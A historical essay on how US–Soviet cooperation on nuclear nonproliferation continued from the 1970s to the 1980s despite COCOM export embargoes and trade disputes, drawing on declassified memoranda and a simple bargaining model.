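The suppliers argued most about how much of a buyer's nuclear industry should be open to inspectors. Canada, whose reactor had produced India's plutonium, wanted full-scope safeguards, which would cover every nuclear facility in the buyer's country. France would accept safeguards only on what the supplier had sold and on material produced with it, because full-scope safeguards would have imposed the NPT's rules on countries that had not joined the treaty.

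The United States had proposed the stricter rule in its October paper but would not now press France to accept it. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council* told Kissinger in September 1975 that Washington could probably isolate France and West Germany but had little leverage to change their policies. If it tried, the talks might collapse. Elliott and Lodal also pointed out that a year earlier, Washington had not known whether France would apply any safeguards at all. Canada gave way, and France agreed only to consider full-scope safeguards later.

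The suppliers completed their guidelines in November 1975. Elliott and Marcum, in *Memorandum From David Elliott and John Marcum of the National Security Council*, list the main conditions for a sale:

- The buyer promises not to use the goods in any nuclear explosive device. This closed the loophole for "peaceful" explosions.
- The buyer protects nuclear material and facilities against seizure and sabotage.
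- Goods on the trigger list go abroad only under IAEA safeguards.
- If the buyer copies an imported enrichment or reprocessing plant, safeguards apply to the copy as well.
- The buyer may not re-export the goods without safeguards, or re-export sensitive technology without the original supplier's consent.

The suppliers also promised "restraint" in transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology, and agreed to consult each other about sensitive cases. The United States had wanted to require suppliers to help run any such plant they sold, but the others made this voluntary. The guidelines were not binding under international law, so each government announced them as its own policy and applied them itself.

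The suppliers' guidelines did not stop the West German sale to Brazil, and they could not stop a country from building plants it had designed itself. They also left out dual-use equipment. In 1978 and 1979, British officials discovered that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network was trying to buy inverters, electrical devices needed to run the centrifuges in an enrichment plant.

The talks may have influenced the suppliers more than the text did. Elliott and Marcum reported, on secondhand evidence, that France had apparently decided to stop exporting reprocessing technology and to cancel a planned sale to South Korea. They thought the talks had made both France and West Germany more aware of the danger.

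### How the Soviets behaved as suppliers

In London the Soviet Union usually sided with the governments that wanted stricter rules. On 11 July 1975 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko raised West Germany's sale to Brazil with Kissinger in Geneva, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their meeting. West Germany was the country that Soviet diplomats had worried about most during the NPT talks. Gromyko believed that Brazil was on the way to making nuclear weapons and told Kissinger that the matter concerned their two states as parties to the NPT. Kissinger did not think Brazil had decided to build a bomb, but he shared the concern. He said he would be prepared to discuss the matter directly with Moscow if the suppliers could not agree on safeguards.

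In 1976 the group admitted East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, along with four West European countries, so the Soviet Union was no longer the only communist member. At a meeting in 1977, Britain and the Soviet Union jointly proposed full-scope safeguards. Most delegations supported them, but France did not, according to *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912*. The new Carter administration also wanted them, but by then France was talking about withdrawing from the group, and West Germany was opposed too. After the IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978, the group did not meet again until the Gulf War had revealed the extent of Iraq's nuclear program.

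Moscow gave up little by its votes in London, so its own sales are a better test of its commitment to nonproliferation. Potter describes a mixed record. The Soviets told the other suppliers that they supported full-scope safeguards in principle but would not impose them alone. In 1976 they agreed to sell India 200 tons of heavy water, and the United States and Canada intervened over the terms. Accounts differ on whether the Soviets had already shipped the first 55 tons by then. In November 1977 India accepted IAEA safeguards connected with the Soviet water, and a second contract followed in December. An American who took part in the discussions said that Soviet officials had at first simply not noticed three ways India could get around the safeguards.

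Moscow also agreed in 1975 to supply Libya with a small research reactor, a legal sale to an NPT party. It assured Washington that it would follow the London guidelines. Soviet officials often said that their customers had to return used fuel, which contains plutonium, though they would not confirm that this applied to Cuba. In November 1982 and January 1983 they worked with Western exporters to close gaps in the trigger list's coverage of centrifuges. Moscow seems to have been a fairly strict exporter that, like France and West Germany, did not want to lose customers to less demanding competitors.

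### Sending uranium to the Soviet Union

Most of the Western governments that asked Moscow in London to restrict nuclear exports to other countries were also restricting nuclear exports to Moscow through COCOM. The London guidelines were meant to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons, while COCOM was directed at a country that already had thousands of them. This difference became a practical problem in two disputes, one about leftover uranium and the other about a power plant.

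The uranium dispute depended on how enrichment works. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors. Power reactors typically need about 3 percent, and weapons usually need about 90 percent. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a small amount with more uranium-235 and a larger amount with less, called depleted uranium or tails. For example, a plant that leaves 0.2 percent uranium-235 in the tails needs about 5.5 kilograms of natural uranium to make one kilogram of 3 percent fuel. The other 4.5 kilograms are tails, which still contain nearly a quarter of the original uranium-235.

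A country short of uranium can enrich the tails again, but this is expensive and gets harder as the concentration falls. If it strips the tails down to 0.1 percent, it needs about six kilograms of 0.2 percent tails, or about three kilograms of 0.3 percent tails, to recover one kilogram of uranium at the natural concentration.

By 1974 companies in several countries, including the United States, were paying Soviet plants to enrich uranium. That September Kraftwerk Union, the West German reactor builder, was negotiating over Soviet enrichment while preparing for talks with Iran, according to a letter in the Wilson Center's archive. Under *National Security Decision Memorandum 250*, which Kissinger issued for Nixon before India's nuclear test, the United States was neutral on Soviet enrichment. An American company could buy it for US-built plants abroad, but US officials were to ask allies whether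 they should limit their purchases to avoid depending on Moscow.

COCOM members disagreed about what to do with the tails. If they stayed in the Soviet Union, Western customers would in effect be giving it uranium. The United States wanted the tails returned. West Germany, Britain and France regarded them as waste and resented paying to ship and store them. The Soviets were willing to keep or return them, as the customer preferred.

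American officials did not know enough about Soviet uranium reserves to judge whether the tails had any strategic value. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep requiring their return, partly because Defense feared that a concession would weaken the nuclear embargo generally. Three other agencies, including ACDA, would have let the Soviets keep tails with 0.2 percent uranium-235 or less, since enriching them again would be too expensive to matter for the foreseeable future. The State Department proposed holding to the American position in COCOM and compromising only if the allies strongly objected.

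In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger recommended the State Department's plan to Ford for two reasons. First, COCOM was reviewing its lists, and giving way on tails might help Washington keep controls on more important goods, such as computers. Second, Washington's new nonproliferation strategy needed close cooperation among nuclear suppliers, so he thought the United States should avoid overriding its allies' interests in COCOM unless American security required it, and he did not think tails met that test.

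Ford agreed. *National Security Decision Memorandum 275* told American officials to keep seeking the return of all tails but, if opposition was significant, to accept the return of only those above 0.2 percent. It also told them to "maintain a cooperative atmosphere" on nuclear matters in COCOM, because the United States needed the other suppliers. A list in the Ford Library dates the memorandum to 10 October 1974, five days after the State Department paper for the Soviet talks.

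The decision shows that nonproliferation policy softened the embargo, but only slightly. Ford offered the concession to keep his allies' goodwill. Moscow had not asked for it and did not much mind where the tails went. Kissinger also hoped the concession would help preserve COCOM's embargo on computers.

### The reactor at Kaliningrad

The planned West German power plant at Kaliningrad was a much larger project. *Options Paper Prepared by the Verification Panel Working Group*, written by an American interagency group, put it at 1,300 megawatts and $540 million, with another $75 million of natural uranium for its first fuel. The Soviets would pay by sending electricity through Poland and East Germany to West Berlin and West Germany. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt valued the plan because it would make Moscow acknowledge in practice West Berlin's ties to West Germany.

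At Washington's request, Schmidt asked the Soviet leaders in October 1974 to accept IAEA safeguards, which the United States had made a condition of its consent in COCOM. The Soviets refused, citing their exemption under the NPT.

The working group saw some reason for the American demand. Many non-nuclear states resented having to admit inspectors when the nuclear powers did not, and they might accept the treaty more easily if the United States applied one rule to all its customers. But the group doubted that this justified a veto in COCOM, which existed to protect Western security. The Soviets had enough material for their weapons and little reason to take more from a German reactor. The more plausible danger was that Soviet engineers would learn something useful for nuclear submarines from long contact with their German colleagues, which inspectors counting fuel could not prevent. The group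 concluded that Washington had obscured the real question, technology transfer, by relying on Moscow to reject safeguards.

American agencies were divided over the reactor as well as the tails:

| Agency | Tails, 1974 | Kaliningrad reactor, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Require their return | Approve only with safeguards, and after a wider study of nuclear trade with communist states |
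| Atomic Energy Commission; from 1975 the Energy Research and Development Administration | Require their return | No objection if safeguards apply |
| State Department | Seek their return, but compromise if allies object | Require safeguards only where there is a substantial risk of diversion |
| ACDA | Leave those at 0.2 percent or less | No specific recommendation, but fit the decision to the suppliers' talks |
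| CIA | No position recorded | A veto would do more harm to relations with West Germany than the sale would do to security |

After the agencies gave their views in May 1975, Kissinger told Ford in another *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that the American position was "untenable". Every other COCOM member was now ready to approve the sale, and the technology dated from before 1968. *National Security Decision Memorandum 298* records that Ford agreed to lift the veto if the Soviets supplied the uranium themselves and promised to use the reactor and its plutonium only for peaceful purposes. In future COCOM cases, the United States would ask nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards only if there was a significant risk that they would divert material.

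These papers make it less likely that American objections ended the project in March 1976, a suspicion OTA reported. By September 1975 Washington had told Bonn that it would no longer insist on inspections. Before Ford's decision, the working group had also warned that Soviet talks with Poland and East Germany about the power line might be deadlocked, and that West Germans would blame the United States if the project failed. The earlier veto may have delayed the project, but the American record fits better with West Germany's official explanation, which was a dispute over electricity for West Berlin.

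The suspicion that Washington was protecting its own reactor industry is harder to dismiss. The working group called the accusation wrong, but it listed protecting American commercial interests among the advantages of blocking the sale.

### A concession to Paris that helped Moscow

France wanted to sell the Soviet Union between six and twelve power reactors. While Washington was trying to bring the French into the London talks, they asked for three changes in American policy:

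- looser COCOM rules on reactor sales
- permission to leave tails in the Soviet Union
- an end to contract terms that gave Washington control over French exports based on American designs

The Americans promised to be sympathetic. By September 1975, Elliott and Lodal warned, the French would to some extent regard these concessions as given in exchange for their coming to London.

In this case, France was seeking the linkage. Elliott and Lodal recommended telling the French about the new rule on safeguards, while reviewing each reactor sale separately. They also wanted to offer the compromise on tails that Ford had authorized a year earlier. The American delegation in COCOM had continued to demand the return of all tails, with support only from Canada, and had not backed a West German proposal essentially the same as Ford's compromise. Elliott and Lodal also suggested promising that Washington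 would not use its own licensing controls to block a reactor sale it had approved in COCOM. Kissinger approved the instructions, although his advisers admitted that they did not know whether any of this would change the French position in London.

The Soviet Union stood to gain from these concessions. Leonid Brezhnev had told Schmidt that the Kaliningrad plant was important to him, but none of these American memoranda records a Soviet threat to leave the suppliers' talks if COCOM blocked the sale. The working group thought Moscow would welcome American approval but doubted that the decision would much affect US–Soviet relations.

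## Did fights over trade and technology damage the nuclear cooperation?

There is no clear case between 1975 and 1987 of Moscow withholding cooperation on nonproliferation to punish a trade restriction. During those years Washington withheld lower tariffs, computers and pipeline equipment, and in 1980 it persuaded its allies to allow the Soviet Union no exceptions to the COCOM embargo. Moscow rejected a trade agreement and took some of its business elsewhere, but it did not clearly retaliate on nuclear matters. The 1980s are a harder test of whether trade disputes damaged the cooperation than the 1970s, which are weak evidence because the embargo was loosening at the time.

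### The trade agreement that Moscow rejected

In October 1972 the two governments signed a trade agreement. The Soviet Union would repay part of its debt from the Second World War, and the Nixon administration would ask Congress to charge Soviet goods the same tariffs as most other imports. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik added a condition to the trade bill that denied the lower tariffs and US government credit to communist countries that restricted emigration. They mainly had Soviet Jews in mind. Congress passed the bill in December 1974 and separately limited new Export-Import Bank lending to the Soviet Union to $300 million over four years.

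Ford signed the trade bill on 3 January 1975. A week later the Soviet government told the United States that it would not bring the 1972 trade agreement into force on the bill's terms, and Kissinger announced the rejection on 14 January. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 people in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, although much of the fall came before Congress voted.

Moscow continued the nuclear cooperation. Soviet delegates came to the London talks in April as planned. In May, the NPT's first review conference met in Geneva. Its final document reaffirmed the treaty's value and found that all parties had kept their basic obligations, though a later CIA paper noted that serious disagreements remained. In July, Gromyko raised West Germany's nuclear sale to Brazil with Kissinger.

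The dispute over the amendment was an easy test for the nuclear cooperation, because nearly everything else survived it too. The amendment withheld tariff cuts and credit but did not change COCOM's lists. OTA's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* reports that the computer sales COCOM approved rose from $120 million in 1974 to $147 million in 1975. American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit that July, and two weeks later Ford and Brezhnev both signed the Helsinki accords on European security. The survival of the nuclear work therefore does not show that either government took special care to protect it.

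### A weather computer and a test site in the Kalahari

The Soviet weather service wanted to buy a Cyber 76 from the American company Control Data. The machine was among the fastest on the market, and American nuclear weapons laboratories used the same basic design. In June 1977 the Carter administration refused the export license because it feared the Soviets would use the computer for military purposes.

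On 6 August Moscow told Washington that South Africa was preparing to test a nuclear device in the Kalahari Desert. A Soviet satellite had passed over the site, which had two test shafts, on 3 and 4 July. In an essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, Bidgood argues that Moscow probably risked exposing a spy by sharing this, since the Americans were likely to wonder why the satellite had looked at that stretch of desert. It is less certain how much Washington learned from the message, because an American satellite had photographed the site on 4 July and Bidgood could not establish when anyone analyzed the pictures.

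Four days after the Soviet message, Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher sent the White House a response. The United States and its allies pressed South Africa for an explanation, and on 23 August Carter told reporters that South Africa had denied intending to develop nuclear explosives. The two powers got South Africa to stop preparing the test, but it still went on to build six bombs.

Soviet newspapers meanwhile accused the United States and its allies of helping South Africa toward a bomb, but Soviet diplomats were milder. When Gromyko raised the subject at the United Nations in September, the American ambassador James Leonard thought his remarks "careful and moderate".

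Bidgood lists several strains on relations at the time, including war in the Horn of Africa, stalled arms talks and Carter's human rights policy, but the computer is not among them. It was probably too small a matter to threaten the cooperation. In this case Moscow also had little to gain by keeping quiet in retaliation, because that would have helped South Africa test its device.

### A computer for the Olympics

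In July 1978 Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, which wanted it for the 1980 Moscow Olympics. The refusal was a punishment for the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky and had little to do with military risk. Carter reversed the decision in April 1979, but the contract eventually went to a French firm.

The episode annoyed the allies more than it hurt the Soviets. West German officials mentioned it to OTA with some bewilderment. They thought American licensing decisions should not depend on current human rights conditions in the Soviet Union. French officials also criticized the refusal, although a French company had profited from it.

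By then the two powers were negotiating a ban on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The talks lasted two years and continued after news broke that Washington planned to deploy a neutron bomb, according to War on the Rocks. In July 1979 the two delegations presented a joint proposal in Geneva, where they often sided with each other against governments that wanted to widen the ban or doubted its value. The ban never took effect, and it would have required the two powers to give up little, because neither relied on such weapons.

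Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers, in June 1979. As in 1975, the nonproliferation work continued despite a trade dispute, and so did most other business between the two governments.

### No exceptions

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in late December 1979. Carter suspended grain sales and shelved export licenses for dual-use goods, as Marks describes. On 3 January 1980, he asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II. In COCOM, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union, a policy that lasted until 1989.

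Washington relaxed its controls on China at the same time. Carter allowed sales of nonlethal military equipment to Beijing and moved China out of the export category it had shared with the Soviet Union. Reagan later let China buy technology at twice the level the United States had allowed the Soviet Union before the invasion of Afghanistan. In 1979 West German officials had told Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) that COCOM might disintegrate if it began to favor China. COCOM survived, but its embargo was now stricter for the Soviet Union than for China, its communist rival.

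Under Reagan, COCOM's members also expanded the embargo. In January 1982 they held their first high-level meeting in 25 years. By 1985 they had added robotics, software, telecommunications switches, dry docks, certain machine tools and equipment for making semiconductors to the control list. They also removed lower-level computers, settling a ten-year argument. The National Academies panel thought the United States could rely on the revised system with much more confidence than a few years earlier.

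The NPT's second review conference ended without a final declaration in the late summer of 1980. The CIA's *The 1985 NPT Review Conference* (1986), a memorandum mainly about the following conference, attributes the deadlock to tension between rich and poor countries. The nonaligned governments had coordinated their positions and refused to accept a bland statement on arms control. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan may still have done some indirect damage, because it had stopped the Senate from approving SALT II, which left the two powers without that achievement to show the conference.

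Moscow was still keen to cooperate in 1981, and the delay that year was mostly on the American side. At IAEA board meetings in Vienna in February, Soviet officials gave the Americans detailed proposals for getting more countries to join the NPT, controlling nuclear exports and strengthening the IAEA. They later complained that Washington was slow to answer. Secretary of State Alexander Haig partly conceded the point in a cable of 5 December 1981, now in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear* file on the Soviet Union, writing that Washington had replied but not in detail.

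Haig told Arthur Hartman, the ambassador in Moscow, to take the matter up with Gromyko, and described the Soviets as mostly strong supporters of restraint in nuclear exports. They had rejected demands from developing countries for free transfer of nuclear technology. Like Washington, they wanted the IAEA to put safeguards ahead of technical aid. They had even suggested reconvening the London suppliers to expand the guidelines. The United States and the main Western suppliers refused because they feared developing countries would accuse them of discrimination.

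Haig also saw limits to Soviet help in cases where he thought the two powers' political interests conflicted. Moscow was Libya's main nuclear supplier, had put little pressure on India over its bomb program, and could have done more to bring Cuba into Latin America's nuclear-free zone. He wanted the Soviets to take back the used highly enriched fuel from Libya's research reactor so that it would not pile up there.

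### Sanctions on a pipeline

Eight days after Haig's cable, Poland's communist government declared martial law. Reagan blamed Moscow, and on 29 December 1981 he stopped American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that built turbines under American licenses. Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver anyway. Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982.

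The pipeline sanctions, which were punishment for Soviet behavior, were separate from the COCOM embargo, but the National Academies panel complained that Washington often failed to distinguish such punishment from controls on goods of military value. The sanctions mainly caused a quarrel with the allies, and did not even stop talks on the superpowers' own weapons. The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), on long-range weapons, opened on 29 June 1982 (Wrenn 1982, *Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START)*), eleven days after Reagan extended the sanctions.

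On 28 October, with the sanctions still in force, Secretary of State George Shultz told Hartman to invite the Soviets to Washington for talks on nonproliferation from 14 to 16 December. The agenda in his cable was full and fairly technical:

- each government's nonproliferation policy
- improvements to IAEA inspections, and a Soviet plan to let inspectors into some civilian plants
- the storage of plutonium under international control
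- unclear items on the trigger list
- controls on dual-use goods with nuclear uses

The United States was offering to discuss with the Soviet Union how to keep dual-use goods from other countries, even though COCOM, at American urging, was refusing every exception to its embargo on the Soviet government.

### How often the two sides met

Accounts of the consultations differ on when they began. Bidgood writes that high-level meetings took place every six months during much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies. But *U.S.-Russia for N-talks* (1984), an Associated Press report in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, dates the series from December 1982. Haig's 1981 cable helps reconcile the two accounts. He wrote that American and Soviet officials had consulted regularly in the past, in Moscow and at the IAEA in Vienna, so the formal series of 1982 revived an earlier practice.

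The two newspaper reports, one from the *Press* and the other the Los Angeles Times's *Non-Proliferation Treaty Talks End on Successful Note*, give this sequence:

| Round | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 1982 | Washington, if the Soviets accepted Shultz's offer |
| 2 | Between December 1982 and February 1984 | Not given |
| 3 | February 1984 | Vienna |
| 4 | November 1984 | Moscow |
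| 5 | April 1985 | Helsinki |

These rounds were about seven months apart on average, so "every six months" is roughly right for 1982 to 1985, though it does not fit 1981 or most of 1982. Haig had planned another discussion at the IAEA in February 1982, but it is unclear whether it took place.

Richard Kennedy, an ambassador at large, led the American side. He met the head of the Soviet atomic energy committee in Helsinki for four days to "harmonize if possible" their positions before the next NPT review conference. He called the meeting successful. Officials usually say this, but the conference later provided some evidence that he was right.

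### When the missile talks stopped

The third round is the most telling because two other sets of nuclear talks had collapsed a few months before. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter from a biography of Paul Nitze, recounts that he led the American delegation to talks on intermediate-range missiles from the autumn of 1981 to the end of 1983. The Soviets walked out in November 1983, when new American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe. The START talks stopped at about the same time. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume XI, START I* records that the two governments later folded them into new talks on nuclear and space arms.

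The nonproliferation consultations went ahead in Vienna in February 1984. In November, the Associated Press reported that the two sides would meet again in Moscow. By then, all their other negotiations on nuclear weapons had been suspended for nearly a year. An American official said there were no plans for other high-level contacts on arms control.

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, by contrast, SALT II never won Senate approval, though both governments informally kept to its main limits for several years. The three-way talks with Britain on a complete ban on nuclear tests also lapsed in 1980, and Reagan did not resume them.

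Trade restrictions caused none of these breaks. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan stopped the SALT II vote, and the deployment of new US missiles in Europe ended the arms talks of 1983. The consultations on nonproliferation survived both, although each was a much greater shock than a canceled computer sale. Their survival is better evidence of durability than anything from the 1970s. The trade disputes may also never have been serious enough to break much on their own, since START opened in the middle of the pipeline sanctions.

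### The 1985 review conference

The NPT's third review conference met in Geneva from 27 August to 21 September 1985, with 86 parties present. According to the CIA's memorandum, US–Soviet cooperation was one of the main reasons it ended in consensus. The two governments had made a "gentleman's agreement" to show restraint over arms control, and their delegations kept it in Geneva. In Moscow, TASS and Pravda violated the spirit of the agreement by attacking Washington's record on nonproliferation. Both delegations readily admitted that arms control had made little progress since 1980, which somewhat weakened the nonaligned countries' criticism. Each had also circulated a document on its help with peaceful nuclear energy, to head off complaints from developing countries.

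The Soviets made a concession of their own while COCOM was allowing no exceptions to its embargo. In February 1985 they concluded an agreement that opened some civilian plants to IAEA inspectors, who visited a power reactor and a research reactor a few days before the conference. Ten years earlier, Moscow had refused to accept inspectors at Kaliningrad. The new agreement had limited practical value because the Soviet Union already had the bomb, and the CIA thought that Moscow had timed the visits for effect.

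The two powers disagreed openly about nuclear tests. At the start of the conference, the Soviet delegate read a message from his country's new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted a complete ban and had already suspended Soviet tests. The United States and Britain insisted on deep cuts in nuclear arsenals first, which isolated them. Mexico threatened to put a test ban resolution to a vote. Soviet diplomats helped work out a compromise, but they had told the nonaligned countries that they would support Mexico if consensus proved impossible.

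In the final declaration, all the parties "except for certain states" regretted that there was still no test ban. The declaration didn't name those states, but everyone knew which they were. The CIA called the passage the first open US–Soviet split on the NPT since the treaty took effect.

William Epstein, writing for the Canadian group Science for Peace, gave a more favorable account of Soviet motives. He thought the Soviets wanted to avoid a vote because their policy was to stand with Washington against the spread of nuclear weapons. Both accounts can be true. Moscow seems to have preferred consensus while preparing to benefit if it failed.

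Other factors helped the conference. Unlike in 1980, the nonaligned countries had not agreed on common positions. Egypt urged Arab and African governments to protect the treaty, and a new third committee made it easier to deal with difficult issues separately. Still, a dispute between Iran and Iraq over attacks on nuclear plants nearly prevented agreement on the last day. West Germany's ambassador, who had no part in the gentleman's agreement, accused Moscow of breaking the NPT's disarmament article by leaving the missile talks in 1983. *Fragile consensus on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, treats the outcome as a compromise made to avoid confrontation, which concealed a lack of enthusiasm for the treaty.

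This makes it hard to say how much the superpowers' cooperation mattered. At least they did not let their wider quarrels wreck the conference. Moscow gained politically from the dispute over nuclear tests and then helped to settle it.

### Milling machines for submarines

In 1987 the American public learned that Norway's Kongsberg and a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba had broken COCOM's rules by selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which helped its navy build quieter submarines. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with hammers outside the Capitol. Marks cites an estimate that the United States might need to spend as much as $8 billion on new ways to track the submarines.

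Congress punished the sellers with a 1988 trade law that barred imports from Toshiba's subsidiary and from Kongsberg for three years. The law also barred the parent company, Toshiba, from doing business with the US government for the same period. But it loosened some other export controls, so the affair did not reverse the general trend in American legislation toward looser controls.

In the Toshiba–Kongsberg case, unlike the earlier disputes, the Soviets got the technology they wanted, so they had no new refusal to resent. The Americans had good reason to feel cheated, so their government was the more likely of the two to let the affair damage the nuclear cooperation.

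The fights over trade and technology did not damage the nuclear cooperation. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev met in Washington and signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. The two countries' UN ambassadors sent the summit's joint statement to the secretary-general (Walters and Belonogov, 1987, *Letter dated 21 December 1987 from the Permanent Representatives*). In the statement, the leaders called the nonproliferation consultations "constructive and useful" and agreed to continue them. They also supported stronger IAEA safeguards and suitable controls on nuclear exports. Relations were improving across the board by then, so 1987 was an easier test than 1984 of whether the cooperation could survive these fights.

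### The disputes side by side

| Trade or technology dispute | Soviet response | Nonproliferation work that followed | State of the embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson–Vanik amendment, January 1975 | Rejected the trade agreement | London suppliers met in April; NPT review conference agreed on a final document in May | Loosening |
| Cyber 76 refused, June 1977 | No known retaliation on nuclear matters | Moscow warned Washington about the South African test site in August | Loosening |
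| Sperry-Univac refused, July 1978 | Turned to a French supplier | Joint proposal on radiological weapons in July 1979 | Loosening |
| No exceptions after Afghanistan, 1980 | Bought grain from other countries | Review conference failed in 1980, mainly for other reasons; detailed Soviet proposals in February 1981 | Tightening |
| Pipeline sanctions, December 1981 to November 1982 | Went on building the pipeline | Formal consultations began in December 1982 | Tightening |
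| Toshiba–Kongsberg affair, 1987 | Had already received the machines | Summit endorsed the consultations in December | Tight, with heavier penalties for violations |

The three disputes of the 1970s are weaker evidence that cooperation could survive such fights than a table of them suggests. The value of approved exceptions to the embargo rose through most of that decade, so Moscow could be refused one computer and still expect to buy others. The embargo tightened while cooperation continued only in the 1980s, and the evidence for this comes mainly from 1980 to 1985, a period with five rounds of talks and one successful conference.

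The cooperation survived, but it may still have been harmed. The London suppliers did not meet during these years, and nearly two years passed between the Vienna discussions of February 1981 and the first formal round. Washington and Moscow might have put more pressure on India or Libya if they had trusted each other more. It is impossible to tell from a list of meetings whether they would have, because a government can keep attending while offering less.

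The historians who know these episodes best have mostly looked for successes. Bidgood wrote her South African study as part of a project to help present-day officials find opportunities for cooperation. Bidgood and Potter (2021), in *End of an Era*, collected seven successful cases from after the Cold War for a similar purpose, and wanted the two governments to revive methods that had worked amid "basic distrust, political animosity, and military competition". On the Russian side, Orlov and Semenov (2021), in *Russia-U.S. Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue*, also emphasize that the two countries kept cooperating despite their differences. These aims are reasonable, but someone who searched Soviet files for requests that Moscow quietly refused after a trade dispute might find a worse record.

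The cooperation later deteriorated. American and Russian experts worked together from 1991 to improve the security of nuclear weapons and materials in Russia, but that work ended in 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea and the United States imposed new sanctions. By the 2018 NPT meeting in Geneva, the two delegations were trading accusations about chemical attacks, missile treaties and NATO's nuclear arrangements. The annexation, the sanctions and the collapse of political relations came so close together that it is difficult to say how much the sanctions contributed to the decline in cooperation.

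## Why could the embargo and the cooperation coexist?

Moscow could have refused to help with nonproliferation until the West sold it the computers it wanted. Nothing in the American records of the treaty talks, the suppliers' meetings or the later consultations suggests that it tried. There are five explanations worth testing:

- Both powers feared that the same third parties would get the bomb.
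- Both already had the bomb, so the embargo did not withhold what the treaty governed.
- The treaty's inspections fell on other countries.
- Separate officials handled the two matters.
- Moscow had little economic means of retaliation.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, because they concern different parts of Moscow's choice. A simple model helps separate those parts.

### When would withholding pay?

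Suppose cooperation on nonproliferation benefits Moscow by v and harms it by c, for example through lost reactor sales or quarrels with friendly governments. Ending the embargo would be worth e to Moscow. If Moscow withholds its cooperation, the West ends the embargo in response with probability p.

If Moscow cooperates, it gets v − c and lives with the embargo. If it withholds, it loses v − c and gains e with probability p, which is worth p × e on average. Withholding therefore pays only if

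p × e > v − c

If v = 10, c = 3 and e = 4, cooperation is worth v − c = 7 to Moscow. Withholding it is worth at most 4, even if the West is certain to give way, so Moscow should cooperate whatever it thinks the odds of that are. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of the three.

This version assumes that cooperation, once withheld, never comes back. A more plausible threat would be a kind of strike, in which Moscow stopped cooperating until the embargo ended and then resumed. Success would bring both the 4 and the 7, and failure would bring nothing. A strike pays if p is greater than 7/11, or about 64 percent. With v and c unchanged, the chance of success that Moscow needs depends on how much it wants the embargo to end:

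| Value of ending the embargo (e) | Chance of success needed if cooperation ends for good | Chance needed if cooperation resumes after success |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | Never pays | 78% |
| 4 | Never pays | 64% |
| 8 | 88% | 47% |
| 16 | 44% | 30% |

The real chance of ending the whole embargo was probably far below most of these figures. Washington could veto the removal of any control, and Congress had kept the Jackson–Vanik amendment even after Moscow rejected the trade agreement. But a smaller concession may have been possible. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025) reports that State Department officials at times favored easing technology controls to encourage Soviet agreement on arms control.

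The model leaves out that possibility because its embargo either ends or stays whole. It also omits partial withholding, such as answering slowly or sharing less, which would have hurt Moscow less and been harder to detect. It doesn't include future bargaining, so Washington has no reason to fear that one concession would invite more demands. It also leaves out anger, though a government that felt humiliated might have stopped cooperating even when it stood to lose by doing so. Finally, it doesn't allow for disagreement inside either government, and it gives Washington no cooperation of its own to withhold.

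In these terms, fear of third parties raises v, and applying the inspections to other countries keeps c low. If the Soviets already had what the treaty governed, e is smaller. The division of work between officials affects p, since diplomats who do not control export licenses cannot offer them. Moscow's lack of economic leverage is harder to assign to one of these variables.

### What each power gained from the other's help

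*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, *Journal of Politics*, 2015) offers the best-developed theory of the cooperation. It combines two older views of the NPT, one that the treaty was a cartel through which the superpowers imposed their will on everyone else, and the other that it was a grand bargain between states with the bomb and states without it.

Coe and Vaynman argue that nonproliferation required both voluntary restraint and coercion. Most governments preferred a world with few nuclear powers and would forgo nuclear weapons if they expected their neighbors to do the same. A few wanted the bomb anyway, and unless someone stopped them, the rest would have less reason to hold back. The superpowers could coerce a handful of states but not dozens, so coercion was feasible only because most states complied voluntarily.

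The two powers also needed protection from each other. If Washington had stopped its allies from building bombs while Moscow helped its own clients get them, Washington would have borne the burden of restraint and become weaker relative to Moscow. Elisabeth Roehrlich explains in *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of reviews of recent nuclear scholarship (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), that Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement "collusion" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and did so at the expense of certain states.

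Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers did not write a treaty in the 1950s because, until well into the 1960s, each saw advantages in letting selected clients have the bomb. France and China then became much more difficult allies as they became nuclear powers, which convinced both superpowers that arming friends was a mistake.

The theory is not about trade, but it suggests a fairly direct reason why the embargo did not end the cooperation. Moscow's reward for cooperating was that Washington kept the bomb from countries Moscow feared. Withholding cooperation to protest the embargo would have put that reward at risk, and more Western computers would not have replaced it.

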